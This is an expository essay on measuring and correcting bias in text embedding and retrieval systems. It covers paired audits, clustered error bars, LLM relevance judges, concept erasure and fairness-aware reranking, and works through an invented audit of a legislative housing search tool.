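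The table shows the average scores of three retrievers for the five query languages in which English had the highest raw score.

| Query language | Own language, raw | English, raw | Own language, corrected | English, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 42.21 | 44.36 | 43.38 | 37.69 |
| Portuguese | 39.76 | 47.23 | 46.08 | 40.55 |
| Spanish | 41.30 | 47.39 | 38.19 | 40.71 |
| Italian | 41.72 | 47.30 | 39.05 | 40.63 |
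| French | 43.74 | 47.84 | 40.05 | 41.16 |

English's lead disappeared for Korean and Portuguese queries and shrank for Spanish, Italian and French queries, where English still leads. Japanese narrowly leads for Korean queries. The strongest preference is therefore for the language of the query in only four of the eight query languages, although Park and colleagues say that it "consistently" moves there.

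The correction may also remove some real preference. One predictor, the language's share of the retriever's own top 50, depends partly on the preference the researchers want to measure. Its correlation with the raw score was 0.99, so the regression comes close to predicting the score from itself. In an ordinary regression, the predictor for matching languages would make the corrected scores for same-language pairs average out to no preference, so how much same-language preference remains depends partly on how strongly the ridge method shrinks the coefficients.

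Park and colleagues argue convincingly that the raw scores need correcting, but it is less clear that their corrected scores measure the models' language preference. A corpus with the same content in every language avoids the problem, because no language has more of the answers. Goworek and colleagues came closer to this with a collection spread evenly across languages, and some models still strongly favored the query's language.

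### Pairs, placebos and equal relevance

Before looking at the results, an auditor should write down what the search is for and which features shouldn't affect the ranking. Otherwise, almost any difference can be interpreted as either bias or good service.

A paired test then changes one feature of a query or document and holds the rest fixed. With paired queries, much of the corpus's influence cancels out. If the collection has twice as many landlord victories as tenant victories, both queries will tend to return more landlord victories, and subtracting one result from the other removes most of this shared skew. But if the collection has no tenant victories on some topic, both queries will return only landlord victories, and the gap will be zero however biased the model is. The auditor should therefore also run the test on a corpus with equal numbers of relevant documents from each side,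 or compare selection rates.

Almost any edit to a text changes its embedding, so a paired test also needs a change that shouldn't matter. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) tested whether adding a document's headings to each passage improves retrieval. It compared the real headings with a placebo, headings from unrelated documents with a similar format and length. On a variant of nDCG@10, the real headings scored 0.010 higher on Wikipedia articles and 0.016 higher on research papers. Since both versions added similar amounts of text, the gain must come from the headings' content.

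In a test of résumés, the equivalent placebo is a new name from the same group, which Seshadri and colleagues included.

The auditor also has to check whether the documents are equally relevant to both queries, since this was doubtful in the minimum wage example. Assessors can judge each retrieved document against both queries without knowing which query or retriever found it. They should judge the results of every retriever in the comparison, which the assessors in the AGORA study of AI policy did not do.

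### Standard errors for related queries

Queries about the same topic tend to give similar results, so ten queries about rent control provide less evidence than ten queries about ten different topics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas that account for this. Let dᵢ be the gap for pair i and d̄ the average over all n pairs. The clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

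where c runs over the topics. The inner sum adds up how far each pair in a topic is from the average. If all the pairs in a topic are off in the same direction, the sum is large and the standard error grows. If they are off in different directions, they partly cancel out. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

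The same formula works for comparing two retrievers if dᵢ is the difference between their gaps on pair i. An auditor who has only the two standard errors and the correlation ρ between the retrievers' gaps can use

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Retrievers often have trouble with the same queries, so the correlation ρ between their per-query scores is usually positive. This makes a paired comparison more precise than an unpaired one.

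Many retrieval studies use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead, as Yadav did to compare biographies across 28 professions. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) argues that it can fail badly on common retrieval data, while the paired t-test remains reliable. The Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the differences, and it tests their average only if the differences are symmetric around their center. Bias audits often produce many differences of exactly zero and a few large ones, so the symmetry condition may not hold.

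Running many tests also produces false alarms. Yadav tested six models on four kinds of stereotype at the 5% level, so about one of the 24 results would be significant by chance even if no model had a preference. Yadav didn't correct for this and relied on patterns across models instead. Kuehlkamp and colleagues chose four comparisons before running their experiment and used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on.

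### Whether geometric scores predict effects in use

An association test like WEAT takes much less work than an audit of search results. If its scores predicted how a system treats people, developers could run the test instead of the audit.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, used hundreds of trained models to test whether bias measured in embeddings predicts bias in the programs that use them. They made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less stereotyped, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. After each change, they computed the WEAT score, a measure of bias in the embeddings, and trained a program on the embeddings either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish. They then compared the program's accuracy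 across groups, for example on hate speech aimed at men and at women.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation that held across the tasks, languages and embedding methods. With word2vec, higher WEAT scores went with a larger accuracy gap on the pronoun task, but with fastText they didn't. Most of the hate speech experiments showed no correlation, and some showed a negative one. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't use WEAT to judge whether they have reduced bias.

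Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the tasks. The correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun task but stayed near zero for hate speech. The pronoun task still had an accuracy gap of about 0.1 when the WEAT score was zero, so a good association score didn't mean that the system was fair.

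Results also depend on the test data. A geometric measure had correlated strongly with bias in use when researchers computed both on the same dataset, but when *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) computed the geometric measure on a different dataset, the correlation almost vanished (r² = 0.025). Even on similar tests, the same current embedding model can give conflicting results. In *Unified Work Embeddings*, the variant with ordinary sentence embeddings scored 1.51 on the engineering test but a statistically insignificant 0.34 on the career and family test.

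Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' result may not apply fully to retrieval. They trained another program on top of the embeddings, and that program could learn to ignore an association or rely on it more heavily. A dense retriever ranks documents directly by embedding similarity, without a second program that could make these adjustments.

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) found a much closer link in models that embed images and text together. In one experiment, they measured whether each photograph of a face was closer to the 25 most positive or the 25 most negative words in a large lexicon. They then used the photograph to retrieve 500 short sentences, each containing one word from the lexicon, and averaged how positive those words were. Across 114 such analyses, covering three models and six groups defined by race and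 gender, the average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.83.

Such a high correlation isn't surprising, because both measures use the same similarity scores on much the same material. The sentences differed in only one word, so only that word could decide their order. In most searches, documents differ far more in subject than in their association with a group. The study shows that associations can pass directly into rankings, but it gives little evidence of how many ordinary rankings they change. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on current text embedding models. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call their association scores indirect evidence, and Yadav notes that a ranking audit is still needed.

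In chat models, a strong association can have almost no effect on decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight chat models to link Chilean surnames to levels of social status, then to score matched applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The probability that Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned to high status was 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but its scores for the applicants barely differed. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a real link, and a chat model can disregard a name in ways that a similarity score can't. Still, the result is another reason to test the outcome directly.

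### Mistakes by language-model judges

An audit may need thousands of relevance labels, and many researchers now use language models to provide them. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models with human assessors on web search passages. On yes-or-no labels, the models called a passage relevant when the humans hadn't in 19% to 45% of cases. They made the opposite error in only 2% to 11%. The models were also nearly as confident when wrong as when right, so discarding their less confident labels wouldn't help much.

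The models' labels depended on more than meaning. When the researchers shortened passages without changing their meaning, the models gave them lower labels. They also added a sentence containing the query's words, but no answer, to irrelevant passages, and concluded that the labels can be highly sensitive to such cues. Labels like these would probably favor BM25, which matches the query's words, and so make an embedding model seem worse by comparison.

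Errors of this kind matter most in a bias audit when they affect one group's documents more than another's. Suppose half of a retriever's formal documents and half of its informal ones are relevant. If the judge accepts all the relevant documents, but also 20% of the irrelevant formal ones and 10% of the irrelevant informal ones, it will label 60% of the formal documents and 55% of the informal ones relevant, a five-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

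Language models are better at comparing whole search systems than at judging individual documents. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four experts and three language models label the relevance of documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. The models' agreement with the experts was only fair to moderate, with a kappa of 0.32 to 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The models also tended to rate relevance too high. But when the researchers used the labels to rank 15 search systems by nDCG@10 or MRR, the models' labels often gave nearly the same order as the experts' labels. The order was less reliable for measures based on precision or recall in the top ten results.

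The ranking of systems can stay the same despite many wrong labels if the errors affect all the systems about equally. An audit of bias depends on differences between particular queries and groups, where errors are averaged over fewer cases. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large comparison by Upadhyay and colleagues in which model and human labels produced similar system rankings overall but agreed less on individual topics.

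The judge may also favor systems that resemble it. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) cites two studies in which model judges favored rankings produced by language models. One of them found no systematic bias against machine-written text, but other studies have found that judges overrate it. An auditor can limit the effect of such biases by having people label a random sample from each group and comparing the judge's error rates between groups. An overall agreement figure would hide the five-point gap in the example above.

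### Queries written by a language model

Language models also write many of the test queries. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that real queries are shorter than synthetic ones. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) found that queries written entirely by a language model contain more conditions than human ones and are too formal.

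If the model is given the answer document when it writes a query, it can also include ideas that a searcher wouldn't know yet. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) examines this problem in first queries, before the searcher has read anything. A tenant might type "landlord kept my money", while a model given the statute might write "return of a security deposit". The second query is much easier to match with the statute, so a test that uses it could miss the difficulty the tenant would have.

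Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks by rejecting any query that shared four consecutive words with its source passage or overlapped with it too much in other ways. A language model then reworded the remaining queries, and each had to pass the same filter again. BM25 ranked the right passage first for only 36.3% of the final 951 queries, so copied words can't have made the test easy. But the filter doesn't catch queries that restate the passage's ideas in different words.

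Giving the model real queries to imitate seems to help it write realistic ones. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, people compared 150 queries made this way with human-written ones and mostly found them equally realistic. Including some real queries is still safer. Tang and colleagues used questions from Reddit and patients.

### What benchmark averages hide

Developers often choose an embedding model by its average score on MTEB, which combines retrieval with other tasks such as classification and clustering. A failure on one task barely changes this average, since a drop of 0.20 on one of 40 tasks lowers it by only 0.005. KaLM-Embedding-12B, for example, had a high average on MTEB but did poorly on long documents.

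Averages also hide differences between the people who search. On a benchmark split evenly between two dialects, a model that scores 0.70 on one and 0.50 on the other has the same average as a model that scores 0.60 on both. Many benchmarks don't record who asked each question, which makes such gaps harder to find.

Effects can also differ between collections. Kuehlkamp and colleagues compared headings written by authors with headings generated by a language model. The author-written headings improved retrieval by 0.013 on Wikipedia but by only 0.001 on research papers, which was indistinguishable from zero. Averaging the two results gives a gain of 0.007, which matches neither collection.

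Evidence from a related field suggests that high-scoring embedding models aren't necessarily less biased on average. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 24 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Those with higher scores on a standard benchmark were better at recognizing safe and ethical answers, but they were no less likely to favor gender and profession stereotypes.

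### An audit of a policy search tool

This invented example follows a full audit. The research office of a state legislature has a tool that searches reports on housing policy and uses a language model to answer staff questions from the ten highest-ranked reports. Some staff use landlords' terms, such as "housing providers", and others use tenants' terms, such as "renters". The office decides that a report's date, place and subject should affect its rank, but the vocabulary of the question should not.

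**The test set.** The archive has more reports that favor landlords than tenants, so for each of 40 topics, the office selects equal numbers of relevant reports from each side. It then collects five real questions per topic, and a staff member writes each one in both vocabularies, which gives 200 pairs of queries. Two colleagues check that the versions in each pair mean the same thing. As a placebo, the office also rewords each question in a way that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "how does" with "in what way does".

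**The first result.** The office uses Tang and colleagues' measures of lean and gap, with landlords in place of the right and tenants in place of the left. The gap averages 0.06 across the 200 pairs, while the placebo's average is close to zero. The ordinary standard error is 0.013, but clustering by topic raises it to 0.02. The 95% interval is therefore

$$0.06 \pm 1.96 \times 0.02 \approx 0.02 \text{ to } 0.10$$

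so the wording does seem to affect the results. A gap of 0.06 amounts to about three replaced reports in every ten pairs.

On the same pairs, BM25 has a gap of 0.04, also with a standard error of 0.02. The embedding model's gap is 0.02 larger, but to judge whether the model adds that much, we need the standard error of the difference, which depends on how closely the two retrievers' gaps are correlated.

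| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | −0.035 to 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | −0.019 to 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.002 to 0.038 |

The office finds a correlation of 0.5. The interval includes zero, so the test shows neither that the embedding model leans more than keyword matching nor that the two lean equally. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02, the office would need a standard error of about 0.007, which would take roughly 1,600 pairs on 320 topics. Adding more questions on the same 40 topics would help much less.

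A second embedding model has a gap of 0.01 on the same pairs. The two models' gaps differ by 0.05, with a paired standard error of 0.015 and an interval of about 0.02 to 0.08. Switching to the second model would therefore probably reduce the effect of wording, even though the comparison with BM25 was inconclusive.

**Relevance.** Assessors who don't know which retriever found a report judge it against both versions of the question. The current model returns an average of 7.0 relevant reports in the top ten and the second model returns 6.9, so the second model's smaller gap doesn't seem to reduce quality much. When the office counts only reports relevant to both versions, the current model's gap falls from 0.06 to 0.05. A small part of the original gap may therefore reflect real differences in meaning between the two versions.

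The office repeats the test on its full archive of reports, because that is what staff search. The current model's gap there is 0.03. On some topics the archive has almost no reports that favor tenants, so both wordings return nearly the same one-sided list. The smaller gap doesn't mean the results are more balanced, and changing the embedding model can't supply the missing reports.

Finally, the office gives each model's top ten reports to the same generator with the same instructions. Because the generator's answers vary from run to run, the office averages four per question, which halves the variance in an example from Miller. Staff who don't know which model supplied the reports rate each answer from −1 (favors tenants) to 1 (favors landlords). The gap between the two wordings' average ratings is 0.05 with the current model and 0.03 with the second. The difference between these gaps,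 0.02, has a standard error of 0.03, so the interval is about −0.04 to 0.08.

Before the audit, the office had decided that a difference of 0.05 in the answers would matter. The interval includes both 0 and 0.05, so the office can't say whether switching models would make a meaningful difference to people who read only the answers. It has better grounds for switching if staff also read the list of reports.

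## Whether correction makes an embedding neutral

If an audit shows that gender affects a search where it shouldn't, an obvious remedy is to remove gender from the embeddings. Researchers have tried this since 2016. The result depends on whether they removed one direction in the embedding space, everything a linear classifier could use to detect gender, or all the information about gender.

### What removing one direction leaves behind

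Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found a gender direction in word2vec, also tried to remove it. For every word without a gendered definition, they subtracted the part of its vector that lies along that direction. They also made each of these words equally close to both members of gendered pairs, so that "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

The correction works perfectly by that measure, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the information was still in the corrected vectors. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women and the 500 most towards men, and used a program to sort their corrected vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

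This happens because removing one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Not all of this remaining closeness is stereotype. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) points out that "chemist" may still have mostly male-leaning neighbors because it belongs near other scientific professions. Separating "chemist" from "physicist" to hide their shared lean would make the embedding worse.

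### Removing more than one direction

Ravfogel and colleagues went further by training a linear classifier to predict the gender lean of words and removing the direction it used. They then trained another classifier on what was left, and so on for 35 rounds. Linear accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten directions from hand-picked pairs like "he" and "she" lowered it only to 80.7%, so much of the information lies where people wouldn't think to look. (LEACE removes linear information in a single step.)

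A small neural network still recovered the lean with 85.0% accuracy, but a different nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance. One classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

Removing all the information means making the embedding statistically independent of the attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that earlier nonlinear methods fell short of this, and propose one that reduces nonlinear dependence in gradual steps. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective:

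$$\text{loss} = \text{mean}\,\|x - d(z,c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(z,c), \qquad z = e(x)$$

An encoder e turns each embedding x into an erased version z, and a decoder d is trained to rebuild x from z and the gender label c. Because the decoder receives c separately, z doesn't need to encode it. HSIC measures dependence and can detect nonlinear relations, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that dependence.

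After this correction, a classifier could identify gender from BERT embeddings of online biographies only about 56% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing. Another classifier could still identify which of 28 professions a person had about 74% of the time. At a similar level of erasure, accuracy on professions was 56% with Akbari and colleagues' method, or 61% when the method used the profession labels.

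*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much information an embedding can keep after an attribute is fully erased from it. The limit is H(X | A), the information in the embedding X that remains once the attribute A is known. If an embedding held 10 bits and gender accounted for 1 of them, at most 9 could survive. Simai and colleagues prove that a perfect version of their method would reach this limit, assuming that everything else in the embedding is independent of the attribute.

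That assumption often fails. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to label tweets as positive or negative, and varied how closely sentiment was linked to the writer's dialect. With no link, linear removal lowered accuracy from 0.76 to 0.75. When 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American Language, it narrowed the gap in how well the classifier worked for the two dialects from 0.45 to 0.15, but lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.67.

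### What erasure would do to a search

None of these experiments measured search results, but the mathematics shows what each kind of removal would guarantee for a ranking by dot product:

| What the method removes | Guarantee for any fixed query |
|---|---|
| One direction | That direction adds nothing to a document's score |
| All linear information, with LEACE | Every group has the same average score |
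| All information | The same share of every group scores above any cutoff |

Two groups can have the same average score but different places in the top results. If two men's profiles score 0.9 and 0.1 and two women's both score 0.5, both groups average 0.5, but a man ranks first.

Fully erasing gender from embeddings does give women and men equal shares of the results, but it can also make a search miss many relevant people. Suppose a staff directory lists 100 women and 100 men, and 20 of the women and 2 of the men are nurses. A manager searches for "nurse" and looks at the top 22 results. If the embeddings are independent of gender, about 11 of those results will be men, of whom at most 2 are nurses, so the search finds at most about 13 of the directory's 22 nurses.

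So complete erasure still imposes a preference on the ranking, that each group's share of the results should match its share of the directory, whatever the user is looking for. Simai and colleagues themselves say that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

### Adding context and rewriting queries

Other corrections change the text given to the embedding model rather than the model itself. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* tested whether adding a sentence such as "This person's gender is unknown" would reduce the association between occupations and gender in 19 models. Only three seemed to respond to the sentence as intended. Many instead placed occupations closer to the female words, which the paper calls over-compensation.

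That description is probably wrong for four of the models. Their scores are what we would expect if every occupation was already closer to the female words before the sentence was added. The same four also did not respond to "This person is a man."

The paper suggests a different fix for searches: run one query that mentions women and another that mentions men, and continue the second search until it has found everything the first one did. In a toy example, this returned all 15 relevant passages, while an ordinary search for the top ten missed some. The comparison favors the new method, since a list of ten can't hold 15 passages. The fix also requires a second search, and the developer has to know about the bias in advance.

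Query rewriting is common in RAG systems, usually to improve accuracy. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on six retrievers, using Fayyaz and colleagues' pairs of documents that differ in length, position, repetition or wording. Asking a language model to rephrase the query reduced the average t-statistic by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02.

Much of this reduction may not be real, because noisier scores make a t-statistic smaller even if the average gap stays the same. For example, with 200 pairs, an average gap of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.08 give a t of about 7.1. Doubling the standard deviation halves t to about 3.5, although the retriever still scores the same documents higher by the same average amount. Goyal and colleagues found signs of this, as scores depended more on the position of the answer and on repeated words after rephrasing.

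Rephrasing the query also did little when several preferences counted against the document with the answer. COCO-DR scored that document higher in 2.0% of pairs with the original query and 3.6% with the rephrased one. Searching with an imaginary answer written by a language model raised the figure to 20.0%, but it nearly doubled COCO-DR's average t-statistic on the separate tests, from 4.09 to 7.66.

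The best result, 26.0%, came from first training the language model on the source article for each pair. A real system couldn't do this, because the article containing the answer isn't known in advance. Every method also adds at least one call to a language model. Goyal and colleagues didn't test whether the generated answers improved.

### Choosing different documents

A system can also correct the list after retrieval. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extend Kim and colleagues' straight-line relation to several documents:

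$$R_b = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_b^p + b$$

Here E_b^p is the average lean of the documents at position p, w_p is how strongly that position affects the generator's answers, and b is the lean that remains when the documents are balanced. The researchers estimated the weights by trying many combinations of documents. Their program, FARO, then takes the 20 most similar documents for each question and adds a bonus or penalty to each according to which side it favors and where it would appear. It tries 81 bonus sizes and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted answer bias is between −0.1 and 0.1.

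The table shows the results with three documents per question. Negative scores are liberal or male, and positive scores are conservative or female. Relevance is 1 if FARO picks the three most similar of the 20 documents and 0 if it picks the three least similar.

| Generator | Political bias, before and after | Relevance | Gender bias, before and after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24, −0.06 | 0.995 | −0.755, −0.082 | 0.932 |
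| Gemma 2 9B | −0.175, −0.14 | 1.000 | −0.468, −0.096 | 0.848 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.36, 0.04 | 0.910 | −0.623, −0.041 | 0.852 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.47, 0.05 | 0.809 | −0.645, −0.082 | 0.836 |

The measured bias met the target in 17 of the 24 combinations of generator, topic and number of documents. This is good evidence that reranking can change answers without retraining the embedding model. The drawback was greater for gender because the collection had fewer suitable documents about women.

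The relevance figures come from GTE-base, the embedding model whose results FARO corrects. If GTE-base scores documents about women too low, the real loss of relevance is smaller than the table suggests. Nobody checked whether the replacement documents answered the questions as well as the originals. FARO also needs a label for each document's side and a separate set of weights for each generator.

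The target applies only to the average over all questions, so a system that always gave liberal answers about taxes and conservative ones about crime could meet it. Refusing to answer counts as zero, so a system that refused every question would have a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem with refusals and say that equal frequencies suit their questions but are not a general requirement.

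Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, aim for a spread of political views instead. They use an ordinary embedding model to measure how relevant each news article is, and a second set of embeddings to measure how much the articles differ politically. To build the second set, their program finds topics covered by both left-wing and right-wing outlets, and a language model describes each side's typical position on each topic. Each coordinate of an article's embedding is how closely the article matches the right's position on one topic minus how closely it matches the left's. At the same level of similarity to the query, this method produced more politically varied results than the other embeddings they tried.

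The extra model makes the system slower, and its labels come from ratings of American outlets rather than of individual articles. The diversity score is the average difference in rating between all pairs of retrieved articles. On a scale from −2 to 2, four articles rated −2, −2, 2 and 2 score 2.67, while four rated −2, −1, 1 and 2 score 2.33. A list with only the two extremes therefore scores higher than one that includes moderate outlets. The score also doesn't measure accuracy.

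### Correction needs a target

All these methods need a rule for when to stop. FARO stops near an even split, while PRISM favors as wide a spread as relevance allows. Even full erasure, which seems only to remove something, makes each group's share of the results match its share of the collection.

The vectors don't determine which rule to use. Suppose a legal aid website has 80 guides from law firms and 20 from tenants' groups, all equally relevant to a question about deposits, and shows ten. As with the editorials on rent control, the two targets give different results. Equal exposure means showing five guides from each kind of publisher, while proportion to the corpus means showing eight from law firms and two from tenants' groups. Equal exposure would give each tenants' guide a 25% chance of appearing and each law firm's guide about 6%, which the firms might reasonably call unfair.

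Equal accuracy applies to the people searching, and would require that tenants who write informally find a usable guide as often as those who write formally. This might take seven tenants' guides, or none if the firms write clearly. A developer could achieve it by making results worse for the formal writers, so equal accuracy also needs a minimum standard.

Using proportion to the corpus as the default still requires judgment, because the number of documents on each side depends on how people built the collection. If 40 of the law firms' 80 guides are copies of one text, the firms have only 41 distinct guides. Whether to count the copies depends on what the proportion is supposed to represent.

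Kim and colleagues' reverse-skewed embedding models add another choice, whether to balance the answers or the sources. These choices are judgments about what the search is for, and a better embedding model would not remove the need to make them.

### When balance misleads

Suppose a parent asks whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no link, but some websites still say there is one. A system that balances the two positions would show five pages for each and give the false impression that doctors are evenly divided.

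PRISM's diversity formula would give its highest score to the most misleading list, an even split, if someone applied it to positions on the vaccine instead of outlet ratings. With the positions coded as −1 and 1, ten pages split evenly score 1.11, a nine-to-one split scores 0.40, and a ten-to-none split scores 0.

Returning results in proportion to the corpus works well if the corpus is a medical library and badly if it is a collection of posts from anti-vaccine forums. Equal accuracy works better here because it requires that parents who distrust vaccines be as likely to find the correct answer as parents who trust them, even if their wording differs. But a historian studying the anti-vaccine movement needs the pages that make the false claim, so the right results still depend on the purpose of the search.

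The editorials on rent control were different because people can disagree about rent control while accepting the same facts. Many policy questions involve both values and facts. Whether a minimum wage is fair is partly a question of values, but how many jobs it eliminates is a factual question on which economists disagree. An embedding model has no reliable way to sort these cases, so a person has to, and that person can be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors would have dismissed the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, so a system that hid every minority position would have hidden it, though it later won its discoverers a Nobel Prize.

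This is a reason to rank by the quality of the evidence and to keep minority claims findable for people who ask for them, but not to give every claim equal space.

### A stated target or an unexamined default

Every target is open to dispute, but leaving the rankings alone doesn't avoid the problem, because the uncorrected ranking also follows a rule. In a retriever trained on MS MARCO, that rule comes partly from which passages Bing found and which ones editors happened to use, and nobody chose it as a fair way to rank guides for tenants or answers for parents.

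People can argue with a stated target much more easily than with a preference that no one has described. Someone who thinks FARO's limit of 0.1 is too loose, or that an even split is wrong for a particular question, can say so and measure the downsides of a change.

This argument supports stating a target, but it doesn't show that every correction is an improvement. Five pages wrongly linking a vaccine to autism are worse than an unexamined ranking that happens to put the medical evidence first. A correction can also appear to work when it doesn't, as query rewriting did when it mostly added noise. Simai and colleagues warn that incomplete erasure "can give a false sense of protection", and users might check the results less carefully if they believe someone has already removed the bias.

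The case for correction is therefore strongest when the developer compares the corrected and original results on real questions and keeps the original embedding if the correction does more harm than good. The housing office could do this fairly easily because it has already said that a question's vocabulary shouldn't affect the results. A staff member who thinks "renters" and "housing providers" signal different needs can challenge that decision.
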